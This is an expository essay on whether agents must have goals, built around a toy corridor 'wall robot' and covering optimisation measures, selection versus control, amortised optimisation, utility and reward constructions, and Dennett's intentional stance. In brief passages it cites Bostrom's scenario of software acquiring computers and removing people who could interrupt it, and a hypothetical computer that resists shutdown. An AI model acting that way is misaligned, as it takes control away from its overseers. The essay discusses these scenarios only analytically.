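If higher-numbered cells rank higher, the wall robot ends in the best of five cells, and its optimisation power is log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits. Halting in cell 3 would have scored log₂(5/2), or about 1.3 bits, and staying in cell 0 would have scored zero. But if lower-numbered cells rank higher, perhaps because the robot's owner wants to keep the far end of the corridor clear, cell 4 is the worst outcome and the same run scores zero. The version with the map contains a ranking that we could use, but the version with one logic gate doesn't, so its 2.3 bits depend on a preference that an observer has added. *Order-theoretic optimization* likewise starts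 from an ordering of states, which one could call a preference ordering, but warns readers to be careful what they assume about the system itself.

The figure also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Counting cells treats all five as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows for a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some default action. The coin-tossing robot has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching cell 4 in four moves, so with that robot as the default, the same run is worth 4 bits. If the default is a robot that does nothing, the chance of leaving cell 0 is zero and the measure becomes infinite.

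Even with a ranking and a default, the measure depends only on the final state. If someone leaves a robot with a flat battery in cell 4, it still scores 2.3 bits when we count cells. Flint's definition avoids this because it depends on whether the system would still reach its target after a disturbance, rather than on how improbable the final state is.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimiser" covers two clusters of things that people ought to keep apart, which he calls selection and control. A *selection* process tries out many options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and then outputs one of them. Nothing is lost if the early tries are bad. A *control* process gets only one try. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies along a single path, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

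The wall robot's score in bits is so uncertain because the robot is a controller. It takes only one path through the corridor, so an observer has to decide which other paths it might have taken and how to value them. A selection process is easier to score, because one can list the options and their scores and compare the output with an option picked at random.

Demski objects that Hubinger and colleagues leave out control. This excludes bottle caps, which have no real sensors or actuators, but also plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without any apparent representation of a target. A guided missile that tracked its target with a simple model of the world and steered by a formula would have no goal in Hubinger's sense, because it wouldn't search. Demski thinks things begin to look like agents at some point before they contain a search.

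In Demski's list of examples, the wall robot belongs near the thermostat, which has a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting deviations. The robot that always goes forward never uses its sensor, but in this corridor it does just as well as the ordinary robot. This is a difficulty for Demski, who says that only a controller's effectiveness matters, not what goes on inside it. If so, it is hard to see why having a sensor should count.

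A controller can also have a selection process inside it. A chess program has to play each game well, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses its moves by searching through many possible continuations. The wall robot with the map does the same on a much smaller scale. We can judge it by how well it chooses on its map and by how well it does in the corridor. If its wheels spin on a wet floor in cell 1, it keeps choosing the best action on the map but gets no closer to the wall. Demski isn't sure whether selection and control are two types of object or two ways of analysing the same object, and the chess program suggests they are at least partly the latter.

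Joar Skalse, who wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger, draws a closely related distinction in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), between systems that solve an optimisation problem and systems that push their environment in a particular direction. A program that finds the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities is the first kind. If someone connected its output to a robot's motors, there would be no reason to expect the robot to go anywhere in particular. A simple agent that learns a table by trial and error is the second kind, since it eventually pushes its environment in a consistent direction, but Skalse says it runs no optimisation algorithm inside.

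Skalse uses the distinction to criticise a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom describes software that searches for a solution to a problem and finds a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who might interrupt it. Skalse objects that Bostrom never explains how a powerful search turns into an attempt to change the outside world.

Skalse compares a computer that solves problems very quickly with one that solves problems and also tries to stop people from turning it off. Both are physical objects, but only the second steers anything beyond its own calculation. Some readers objected that any program rearranges the matter of the computer it runs on, so every solver already acts on its environment. This seems to miss Skalse's distinction, but it does show why Flint can count his square-root program as an optimising system, since the program's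 target is a state of the computer's own memory.

### Answers worked out in advance

A machine may contain no search because the searching took place earlier. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* distinguishes *direct* from *amortised* optimisation. A direct optimiser computes the best answer, or an approximation to it, when a problem comes up, while an amortised optimiser applies a fixed function that it has already learned. The term comes from spreading a cost over many uses. Learning the function may take a lot of computation, but each answer then takes little.

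The wall robot with the map is a very small direct optimiser. Suppose an engineer runs its program once with the sensor off and once with it on, records the outputs "forward" and "stay", and replaces the program with a logic gate that gives the same outputs. The new robot behaves exactly like the old one and uses less power. Hubinger and colleagues would say it is no longer an optimiser, only a product of optimisation. In Millidge's terms, we could call it an amortised optimiser. They would agree about what the engineer did and what the gate does now, so this part of the difference is only about terminology.

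But Millidge's distinction also depends on the robot's history. Suppose another engineer chooses each row of the table by tossing a coin. One time in four, this produces the same gate. The two robots are then identical inside and out, but only one stores the result of an earlier search, and nobody could tell which by examining them. This matters little for a table with two rows. Coin tosses are very unlikely to produce a table with thousands of rows that all work well together, so such a table is good evidence of an earlier search.

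Few complicated systems use only direct or only amortised optimisation. The same summary treats the two as ends of a spectrum and suggests that people use a mixture of both. Someone driving home along a familiar road acts mostly on stored responses, but has to work out a new route if the road is closed. Whether a system could do well in many different places without this kind of search is a separate question.

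### Four combinations

If we combine the textbook definition of an agent with the convergence account of optimisation, there are examples of all four combinations:

| | Optimiser | Not an optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | wall robot with the usual table | wall robot with a fixed rule to stay |
| Not an agent | ball settling in a bowl | satellite in orbit |

The table doesn't count the ball in the bottom row as an agent. The ball could be described as observing the slope and acting by rolling, but this adds nothing to the mechanics, which already predict where it will go.

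On the account by Hubinger and colleagues, the wall robot stays in the left-hand column as an optimiser if it runs on the map, but moves to the right-hand column if it runs on a logic gate. The ball also moves to the right-hand column, because it doesn't search for anything. Flint's square-root program can take the ball's place in the bottom left cell. It searches for a better estimate, and while it runs it receives no observations and does nothing to the world outside the computer.

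A robot can also be an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition without converging. Suppose a robot with a map scores each action by how much battery power it saves, so it always stays where it is. It contains a search, which makes it an optimiser for Hubinger and colleagues, but it doesn't converge because it remains in whichever cell it starts from. On Yudkowsky's measure, the place of every entry depends on how outcomes are ranked. Even the satellite scores highly if someone ranks its present orbit above all others.

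Unlike these changes, a narrower definition of an agent can empty the top right cell. Dovetail, a group that works on the foundations of agency, describes an agent as a special type of optimisation process, which is "trying" to make changes in a way that a ball rolling into a valley is not. Hubinger, replying to Skalse, uses "agent" only for an optimiser that searches over its own actions. On either usage, a robot with a fixed rule to stay isn't an agent.

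## Can every agent be described as maximising something?

One can write down a utility function that is maximised by any given agent with a definite policy, even a robot with a fixed rule to stay where it is. This is probably the strongest argument that every agent must have a goal, because its proof is short and doesn't depend on any disputed definition of an optimiser.

### A utility function for any policy

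Take any deterministic policy π, meaning one that gives exactly one action after each history. Define a utility function U over complete histories:

U = 1 if every action in the history is the one that π gives at that point

U = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π produces a history with utility 1, whatever the environment does. No history has a higher utility, so no policy can have a higher expected utility than π. Only policies that never act differently from π in practice can match it, because any chance of acting differently brings some chance of getting 0, which lowers expected utility below 1.

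For the wall robot, going forward four times from cell 0 and then staying has a utility of 1. If the robot pauses once in cell 2 on the way, the utility is 0, even though it still reaches the wall. For the robot that always stays, staying for all six steps has a utility of 1, and any other six-step sequence has a utility of 0.

An earlier version of Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011) contained this construction. Rohin Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses a slightly different one, in which each action scores 1 if the policy would take it after the history so far and 0 if not. Shah's version works if the run never ends, but it can fail if the agent's actions affect how long the run lasts. Suppose a robot's policy is to press its own off switch at the first step, and to stay still at every later step if it is still running. Pressing the switch scores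 1 and ends the run. Leaving it alone scores 0 at first and then 1 each time the robot stays still, so in any run of more than two steps the robot would score higher by departing from its policy. U avoids this problem because a single departure from the policy makes the utility of the whole history 0.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) solves the problem by assigning a reward of 0 to any action the policy might take and −1 to every other action. Following the policy then gives a total reward of 0, which is the maximum. This reward also works for policies that choose at random, but other policies then score equally well. For example, a robot that tosses a coin between "forward" and "stay" gets the same total as one that always goes forward.

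The constructions show that every agent's behaviour matches that of a maximiser of some utility function. Such a match is usually called *as-if optimisation*, and it does not establish what produces the behaviour.

### Why such a utility function predicts nothing

Working out U for a history requires knowing what π does at every step, so an observer who is given U learns nothing about the agent that wasn't already in the policy. The plain and latching wall robots have different versions of U, but both versions assign 1 to the ordinary run from cell 0, so an observer who has seen only that run can't tell which version belongs to the robot.

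An engineer who tried to build a machine that maximises U would run into the same difficulty. To score an action, the machine must first compute which action π gives, so it needs a copy of the original controller. Once the copy has produced an action, comparing that action with the alternatives does not change what the machine does. Someone could reasonably call the machine a maximiser because it compares scores, but π still determines every action it takes.

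We also can't infer from the existence of U that an agent will protect itself or gather resources. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. If the robot were maximising its number of twitches, it would have a reason to keep its battery charged, since it can't twitch with a flat battery. But U doesn't count twitches. If the robot's policy is to twitch until the battery runs out, a history in which it does so has the highest possible utility, and plugging itself in would be a mistake.

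AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies the same reasoning to a single history. Whatever an agent did, it could have had a utility function that ranked that history above all others. Shah concludes that maximising a utility function doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and some behaviour isn't directed at a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this argument is technically sound. It objects only that Shah misses a connection between goals and the coherence arguments, which derive utility maximisation from consistency in an agent's preferences.

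This makes the proof a poor objection to Flint. It shows that "every agent maximises something" is true, but only in a sense that rules out no behaviour.

### Rewards that fit everything, and rewards that don't

An even simpler way to make a policy optimal is to give the same reward whatever happens. Every policy is then optimal, so a constant reward always fits the data. Ng and Russell (2000) ran into this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* when they tried to recover a reward function from optimal behaviour.

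With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 as much if it comes one step later, 0.81 as much if it comes two steps later, and so on. The *value* of a state is the discounted total of all rewards from that state onwards. If the wall robot gets a reward of 1 at every step regardless of what it does, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for every policy.

Ng and Russell also characterised all the other reward functions that make a given policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the agent's current state, the agent gets that reward whichever action it takes next, so the current state's reward doesn't affect which action is best. A policy is therefore optimal if, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the standard equation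 for optimal behaviour.

In the corridor, this means that each cell must have at least as high a value as the cell before it. If the rewards for the five cells are r₀ to r₄, the wall robot's policy is optimal exactly when:

r₃ ≤ r₄

r₂ ≤ 0.1r₃ + 0.9r₄

r₁ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.09r₃ + 0.81r₄

r₀ ≤ 0.1r₁ + 0.09r₂ + 0.081r₃ + 0.729r₄

The numbers on the right of each line add up to 1, so the reward in a cell can be at most a weighted average of the rewards in the cells ahead. If it were higher, the robot would do better to stop in that cell.

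Many reward functions pass. One gives a reward of 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, and another gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in order. Rewards of 0, 0, 0.5, 0 and 1 also pass, although cell 3 then has a lower reward than cell 2. Nobody can tell which of these to choose by watching the robot in its ordinary corridor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the problem remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, though watching some kinds of agent in sufficiently different environments helps.

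A reward of 1 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere doesn't pass, because the robot drives straight through cell 2. This is the first restriction on the robot's behaviour. U imposed no such restriction because it could depend on the robot's actions, whereas these rewards depend only on where the robot is. The mathematics doesn't require rewards of this kind, but people who say a machine has a goal usually mean that it is trying to bring about some state of the world.

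### The wall robot with a real goal

Suppose someone proposes that the wall robot wants to be in cell 4. We can express this as a reward of 1 for each step in cell 4 and 0 for each step anywhere else. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The value in cell 4 is 10 because the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The robot needs four steps to get there from cell 0, so the value in cell 0 is 0.9⁴ × 10, or 6.56. If it waited one step before setting off, it would get only 5.90. "Forward" is therefore the single best action in cells 0 to 3. In cell 4 the two actions tie, because the wall stops the robot from moving forward. A penalty of 0.1 for each "forward" would break the tie in favour of "stay" and leave the best actions in the other cells unchanged.

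The goal fits everything the robot has done so far. Now we put a barrier in cell 2, open a five-step side passage from cell 1 to cell 4, and give the robot an extra action for following it. A maximiser that knows the layout will take the passage from cell 1, since 0.9⁵ × 10 is 5.90 and staying put earns nothing. The wall robot drives up to the barrier, its bump sensor comes on, and it stays in cell 1 for ever with a total of 0. Unlike U, the goal of being in cell 4 led to a definite prediction, which was wrong.

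One could argue that the robot does want to reach cell 4 but doesn't know about the passage. This is reasonable for some machines. The version of the robot with a map would also stop at the barrier, because its program assumes that the sensor comes on only in cell 4. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, so we can't fully predict what an agent will do from its goal without specifying what it knows. For the version with one logic gate, we can see from the circuit that it stores nothing about passages or cells, so the argument would have to attribute beliefs to it that it has no means of storing.

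Another defence is to change the goal. Perhaps the robot's goal is to touch any wall, and the barrier counts as one, so stopping in cell 1 is right. We can test this by removing the barrier, building a rear wall behind cell 0, and adding an action for reversing. From cell 1, the robot could reverse into the rear wall in one step, which is worth 9. Going forward takes three steps and is worth only 7.29, but the robot still goes forward. If it starts in cell 0, it is already touching the rear wall and could earn 10 by staying, but its sensor is on the front, so it drives away and gets 7.56.

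The robot's goal might instead be to have its front bumper against a wall. Reversing wouldn't achieve that, so the robot's behaviour fits this goal. But if the robot can also turn round on the spot, it could turn in cell 1 and drive one cell to the rear wall. That would take two steps and be worth 8.1, yet the robot still goes forward, which is worth only 7.29.

| Reward of 1 for each step … | Change to the robot's world | Best option from cell 1 | What the robot gets |
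|---|---|---|---|
| in cell 4 | barrier and side passage | take the passage: 5.90 | 0 |
| touching any wall | rear wall and reverse action | reverse: 9 | 7.29 |
| with its front bumper against a wall | rear wall and turning on the spot | turn and drive back: 8.1 | 7.29 |

A penalty of 1 for turning would make the last option worth 7.1, and the goal would then fit the robot's behaviour in cell 1. It would still fail in cell 0, where turning would be worth 8 and going forward only 6.56. A larger penalty would fix that too. But the reward would then penalise turning because the robot doesn't turn, and every other action someone might add would need a similar penalty. Eventually the reward would penalise every action that isn't in the robot's two-row table, which is the reward used in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

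Levine gives a similar example, in which a thermostat built to warm a room is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room is cold, the thermostat switches its output on, which makes the room colder and keeps the air conditioner running. Saying that the thermostat's real goal was to switch its output on when the room is cold would only restate its rule.

Changing a proposed goal after a failed prediction can be reasonable. People do it with each other all the time, and a better guess about someone's aims can help them predict what that person will do next. But each new goal proposed for the robot accounted for the previous failure and then failed at the next change to the corridor. The rule predicted the robot's behaviour in every case without revision.

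### Which control rules minimise a cost

In the 1960s, a control engineer and an economist each worked out exactly which behaviour fits a utility function of a certain restricted kind. Rudolf Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964) identifies which controllers, among those whose output is proportional to what they measure, minimise some weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort over time.

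A simple case shows what the answer looks like. Let x be how far a chemical reactor is from its proper temperature. The reactor is unstable, so that any error grows if nobody corrects it. Let u be the heating or cooling that the controller applies:

dx/dt = x + u, with u = −kx

The error dies away if k is greater than 1. Now look for a cost of the form qx² + u², added up over time, where q says how much errors matter compared with effort and can't be negative. The standard method for finding the best controller gives

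q = k² − 2k

For k = 3, q is 3, so this controller is optimal if errors matter three times as much as effort. For k = 1.5, q is −0.75. The controller keeps the reactor stable, but it would be optimal only if errors were rewarded, so no cost function of the permitted form fits it.

The controller with k = 1.5 uses as much effort as the one with k = 3 but leaves more error. Starting from an error of 1, the total squared effort is k²/(2k − 2), which is 2.25 for both. The total squared error is 1/(2k − 2), which is 1 for k = 1.5 and 0.25 for k = 3. The weaker controller's response is smaller for a given error, but the error lasts so much longer that the total effort is the same. Anyone who cared about both small errors and low effort would choose k = 3, however they weighted the two.

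Kalman's general test, for linear systems with a single control signal, is roughly that feedback must not make the system more sensitive to variations at any frequency. Many controllers that work fail this test. But the test depends on which terms the cost may include. If the cost may also include the product of x and u, we can use (u + kx)², which is zero whenever the controller follows its rule and positive otherwise. Every linear controller minimises a cost like this, including the one with k = 1.5. This cost is still quadratic, but it restates the rule in the same way as U.

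### Which purchases fit a utility function

Sydney Afriat took a similar approach to shoppers in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1967). He asked when a finite list of purchases, with the prices at the time, could have come from a shopper maximising the same utility function throughout. He also required that the shopper could always do better by spending a little more, since without this requirement a constant utility function would fit any purchases.

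Suppose that on Monday apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and a shopper buys one apple and two loaves for £5. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two apples and one loaf, again for £5. Tuesday's basket would have cost £4 on Monday, leaving the shopper £1 to spend, so Monday's basket must be better. But Monday's basket would have cost £4 on Tuesday, so by the same reasoning Tuesday's basket must be better. No utility function of the permitted kind fits both purchases.

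Afriat showed that a suitable function exists exactly when one can give each purchase i a utility uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, which is roughly the worth of an extra pound on that occasion, such that for every pair of purchases:

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of basket j at i's prices − cost of basket i at i's prices)

For the shopper, the difference in brackets is −1 in both directions, so the condition requires Tuesday's utility to be lower than Monday's and Monday's to be lower than Tuesday's. If the data contain no such contradiction, the numbers can be calculated straightforwardly and used to build the utility function.

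Like Kalman's, this result means little if the utility function can depend on too many things. If it can depend on the day, for example, a shopper who prefers loaves on Mondays and apples on Tuesdays is consistent. The test also needs data in which choices could conflict. If the shopper's budget rises from week to week while prices stay the same, and the shopper always spends all of it, no purchases can fail the test, so passing it means as little as the wall robot's success in its ordinary corridor.

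### Behaviour that no Markov reward captures

Reinforcement learning usually requires a reward function to be *Markov*, meaning that it may depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on the rest of the history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who wants to choose a reward that will lead a learning agent to carry out a task. The designer might describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths that the agent could take through its environment. The paper proves that, for each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

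One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is Bob's position. Alice doesn't mind which of the four directions he chooses. If a Markov reward makes always going north and always going east both optimal, then both directions are optimal in any square that Bob can reach by either policy. Bob could then switch between them without losing any reward, so no Markov reward puts the four acceptable policies above all the others.

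The reasoning is easier to check in a smaller case based on another of their examples. Bob passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants him to press red in exactly one room. Pressing red or blue earns him r₁ or b₁ in room 1, and r₂ or b₂ in room 2. The two acceptable policies earn r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂, while red–red and blue–blue earn r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂. Both pairs add up to r₁ + b₁ + r₂ + b₂. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum M, then red–red and blue–blue must also earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so both earn exactly M, and all four policies are optimal.

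These results are consistent with the proof that any policy can be made optimal, because that proof deals with one policy at a time, whereas Alice wants to allow several policies and exclude the rest. A minor limit applies even to single policies, since no Markov reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses such a case. The wall robot that always stays and the one with the reversed table provide another, because neither leaves cell 0 if it starts there.

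Such failures aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of a range of small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the policies within a set became less alike. They also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, the method calculates how often the policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. It then looks for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than these near neighbours.

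They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them. So an observer who finds a different goal for the wall robot in each altered corridor hasn't yet shown that it has any single goal.

Abel and colleagues prove these results for a given set of states, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* emphasises. If the state in room 2 includes which button Bob pressed in room 1, Alice can give him 1 for pressing the other colour in room 2 and 0 for everything else. Allowing more than one reward signal has a similar effect. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward with several numbers at each step can characterise any set of deterministic policies. These extensions help a designer specify a task, but they are less useful to an observer who wants to know whether a machine has a goal,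 because the more behaviour a class of rewards can fit, the less evidence a fit provides of a goal.

The latching wall robot shows how much can depend on what counts as the state. *A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a setting where only the final state matters, with no rewards along the way. Suppose the state is just the robot's cell. On its first run from cell 1, the robot could stay there but ends in cell 4, so cell 4 must be at least as good as cell 1. After someone lifts it back into cell 1, it could drive to cell 4 again but stays, so cell 1 must be at least as good as cell 4. The same argument applies to cells 0, 2 and 3, so all five cells must have equal scores, and equal scores fit any behaviour. But if the state also includes the robot's stored bit, we can give the final state a score of 1 when the bit is on and 0 when it is off. The robot then behaves as it would if its goal were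 to have touched the wall at least once.

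## When does a goal describe behaviour better than a rule?

Some goal will fit almost anything a machine does, so the fit alone is poor evidence that the machine has that goal. A further test is whether people can predict the machine's behaviour better from the goal than from a rule. This test goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them.

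### Dennett's thermostat

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* relies on the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

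The intentional stance works on people almost all the time. Dennett also applies it to clams, chess computers and even lightning, which an electrician once told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". He even describes a thermostat as shutting down the boiler once it believes that the room is warm enough.

A rule predicts the thermostat's behaviour just as well as a goal does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A rule describes a falling stone better than a goal does, because Newton's laws directly give its parabolic path, while someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it takes that path.

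The wall robot is similar to the thermostat. The rule "go forward unless the bump sensor is on" and the goal "get to the wall and stay there" are about the same length, and both predict everything the robot does in its ordinary corridor.

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who mostly agreed with Dennett, thought Dennett should not have attributed goals to the thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes a *unity condition*, under which attributing a goal is legitimate only if the goal groups together episodes that have nothing simpler in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of some chemical in the water. One stimulus-response rule covers all of this behaviour, so there is no reason to add that the animal wants food. Another animal might seek food in many different ways, prompted by many different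 signs. "It does what will get it food" then covers cases that no single stimulus-response rule covers, and an observer can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit without knowing how it will do so.

By this condition, neither the thermostat nor the wall robot should be described as having a goal, since one short rule is enough to describe what each does. The case for attributing a goal is much stronger for the delivery robot whose four thousand rules bring it home to charge. Bennett accepts that the condition is a matter of degree, but gives no way to measure the degree.

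### Weighing devices against goals

Orseau and colleagues imagine an observer who has recorded a system's inputs and outputs and wants to know how probable it is that the system is an "agent" rather than a "device". Their word "agent" already means an optimiser. They use "system" for what Flint calls an agent, and a system may turn out to be either an "agent" or a "device" in their sense. To avoid confusion, "goal-seeker" will stand for their "agent" here.

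A *device* is a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible output. The observer starts with a whole set of devices and gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of the recorded run, if the system is a device, is the weighted average of the probabilities that the devices give it:

M_d = Σ (weight of device d) × (probability of the run under d)

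Goal-seekers need an extra step, because a goal doesn't directly give a probability for an action. For each utility function in a chosen set, the observer works out the best actions in every situation. A goal-seeker takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know ε, they average over all values from 0 to 1. A weighted average over the goals then gives M_g, the probability of the run if the system is a goal-seeker.

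The observer begins by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

P(goal-seeker, given the run) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Kovarik leaves it to the observer to decide which architectures are agent-like. Orseau and colleagues make that decision explicitly by writing down a set of rules and a set of goals, then compare the two on the same data.

### The grid-world results

The method was tried on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react only to the triangle's last action and the kind of cell in front of it. These have 24 combinations, which allow more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. There are only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

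Each result is a negative log likelihood, a score of −ln p, where p is the probability that a description gives the run. A lower score means a better prediction, and a gap of 2.3 means that the description with the lower score gave the run about ten times the probability that the other did.

| Behaviour | Devices | Goal-seekers | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| turning at walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | over 100 billion to 1 for a device |
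| running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 290 million to 1 for a device |
| straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for a goal-seeker |
| roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for a goal-seeker |
| switching between balloons | 64.49 | 30.30 | about 700 trillion to 1 for a goal-seeker |
| moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

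The odds follow from the gaps between the scores. For turning at walls, the paper's two scores differ by 25.46, although it also prints a figure that implies a gap of 17.24. Both gaps strongly favour the device description.

In the random run of 100 steps, the device description won by default, as neither mixture found a pattern. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.63, better than either mixture.

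The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon on the roundabout route, though 36 would have been enough. It still counted as a goal-seeker, because the balloon was hard to reach and few of the devices' simple reactions would have led there.

In the switching run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. If each goal-seeker must keep one goal throughout, its score is 92.14, and a device explains the run better. Orseau and colleagues therefore allow the goal to change, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Each switch makes the run less probable, so the observer can't explain everything by supposing a new goal at every step. This deals with the problem that changing reward functions caused for inverse reinforcement learning, at least when changes are rare.

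### Why following walls comes out as a device

Orseau and colleagues think the triangle stops seeming like an agent once someone states its rule, which is to turn when there is a wall in front, though they admit it is tempting to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. The triangle meets the same few situations repeatedly and always reacts in the same way, so after one or two laps a device description predicts nearly every step. None of the four balloons explains the route as a goal, so a triangle seeking one would have to be making mistakes much of the time.

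But avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals. The score of 45.55 shows that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon, but not how well some other goal would have done. In another respect, the contest favoured the goal-seekers, because they could use the triangle's exact position and the layout of the grid, while the devices could use only its last action and the kind of cell in front of it.

The wall robot is a small example of how much such choices matter. In its six-step run from cell 0, it goes forward four times and then stays twice. Suppose the devices react only to the bump sensor, and the observer starts with no idea what they do whether the sensor is on or off. The first "forward" then has a probability of 1/2. Because the observer learns from each step, the next three have probabilities of 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and the four multiply to 1/5. The two steps at the wall give 1/2 × 2/3,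 or 1/3, so the whole run has a probability of 1/15.

Suppose that the only candidate goal is to be in cell 4. Averaged over all levels of carelessness, four best actions in a row have a probability of 1/5. At the wall both actions are equally good, so a goal-seeker chooses at random twice, which lowers the probability to 1/20. If moving carries a small penalty, "stay" becomes the single best action at the wall, and six best actions in a row have a probability of 1/7. If the observer thinks that any of the five cells could be the target, most of the candidate goals give the observed actions a low probability, which lowers the average.

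| Goals the observer considers | Devices | Goal-seekers | Probability of a goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| be in cell 4 | 1/15 | 1/20 | 43% |
| be in cell 4, with a small cost for moving | 1/15 | 1/7 | 68% |
| be in one of the five cells, with the same cost | 1/15 | 27/700 | 37% |

If the devices may also react to the previous action, as in the grid world, they have more to learn. Their probability falls to 1/32, and the plain goal in the first row rises to 62%. The robot did the same thing in every case, so, as with the thermostat, the observer's assumptions can determine whether a goal or a rule describes it better.

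### AlphaGo without its search

A system can be easier to describe by a goal than by a rule even if it does no search at run time. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, normally searches through possible continuations, but its *policy network* can suggest a move from the position alone. This network is as reactive as the wall robot, and it plays Go at a high level without the search. Writing out its rule would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the goal of winning at Go is very simple to express, as Orseau and colleagues point out.

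Ray Solomonoff devised a prior that makes the idea of a short description exact. It treats each device as a program and gives it a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. A device with millions of separate numbers starts with almost no weight, so it needs an enormous amount of evidence to match the weight of a device described by a short goal.

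A program can include a planner, which takes a goal and works out the best action, so "planner plus goal" is itself a device, longer than the goal alone by the fixed length of the planner. Under Solomonoff's prior, a goal can therefore never beat the best device by more than that fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But if the time goal-seekers spend planning isn't penalised, nearly everything may start to look like a goal-seeker, so they also propose penalising goals by counting their length twice. This is hard to justify except as a way of keeping the comparison fair.

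In practice, predicting behaviour from a goal also requires someone to work out which actions would achieve it. An ordinary player who knows that the network's goal is to win can predict that they will probably lose to it, but not where it will put its next stone. The forum essay *Reducing Agents* treats the idea of an agent as an abstraction that gives up some accuracy to make prediction faster. Its example is a Connect 4 robot that explicitly searches for winning moves. If someone covers the top of the board for a few seconds just as the robot drops its piece, the robot lets go anyway and carries on as if it had moved. The goal of winning would lead an observer to expect it to wait, whereas reading its source code would let them predict exactly what it does.

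A goal can describe behaviour better than a rule by being more accurate or by taking less work to use. Someone with the source code and unlimited time would never need the goal. Without them, a goal may be the only usable description of a Go program, but it saves no effort with the wall robot.

### Goals against chance

Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a rule does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a later measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), of how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. MEG also starts from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal when it helps us predict.

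Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy's actions are. For each average utility that some policy could earn, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that earns it. These policies represent goal-seekers at every level of skill, with no further assumptions about how they behave. MEG picks whichever of them best predicts the real policy π and compares its predictions with chance:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(action taken) − ln(1/n) ) ]

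Here π′ ranges over the most random policies, the sum runs over all decisions, n is the number of options at each decision, and E_π is the average over what the real system does. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms, so 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

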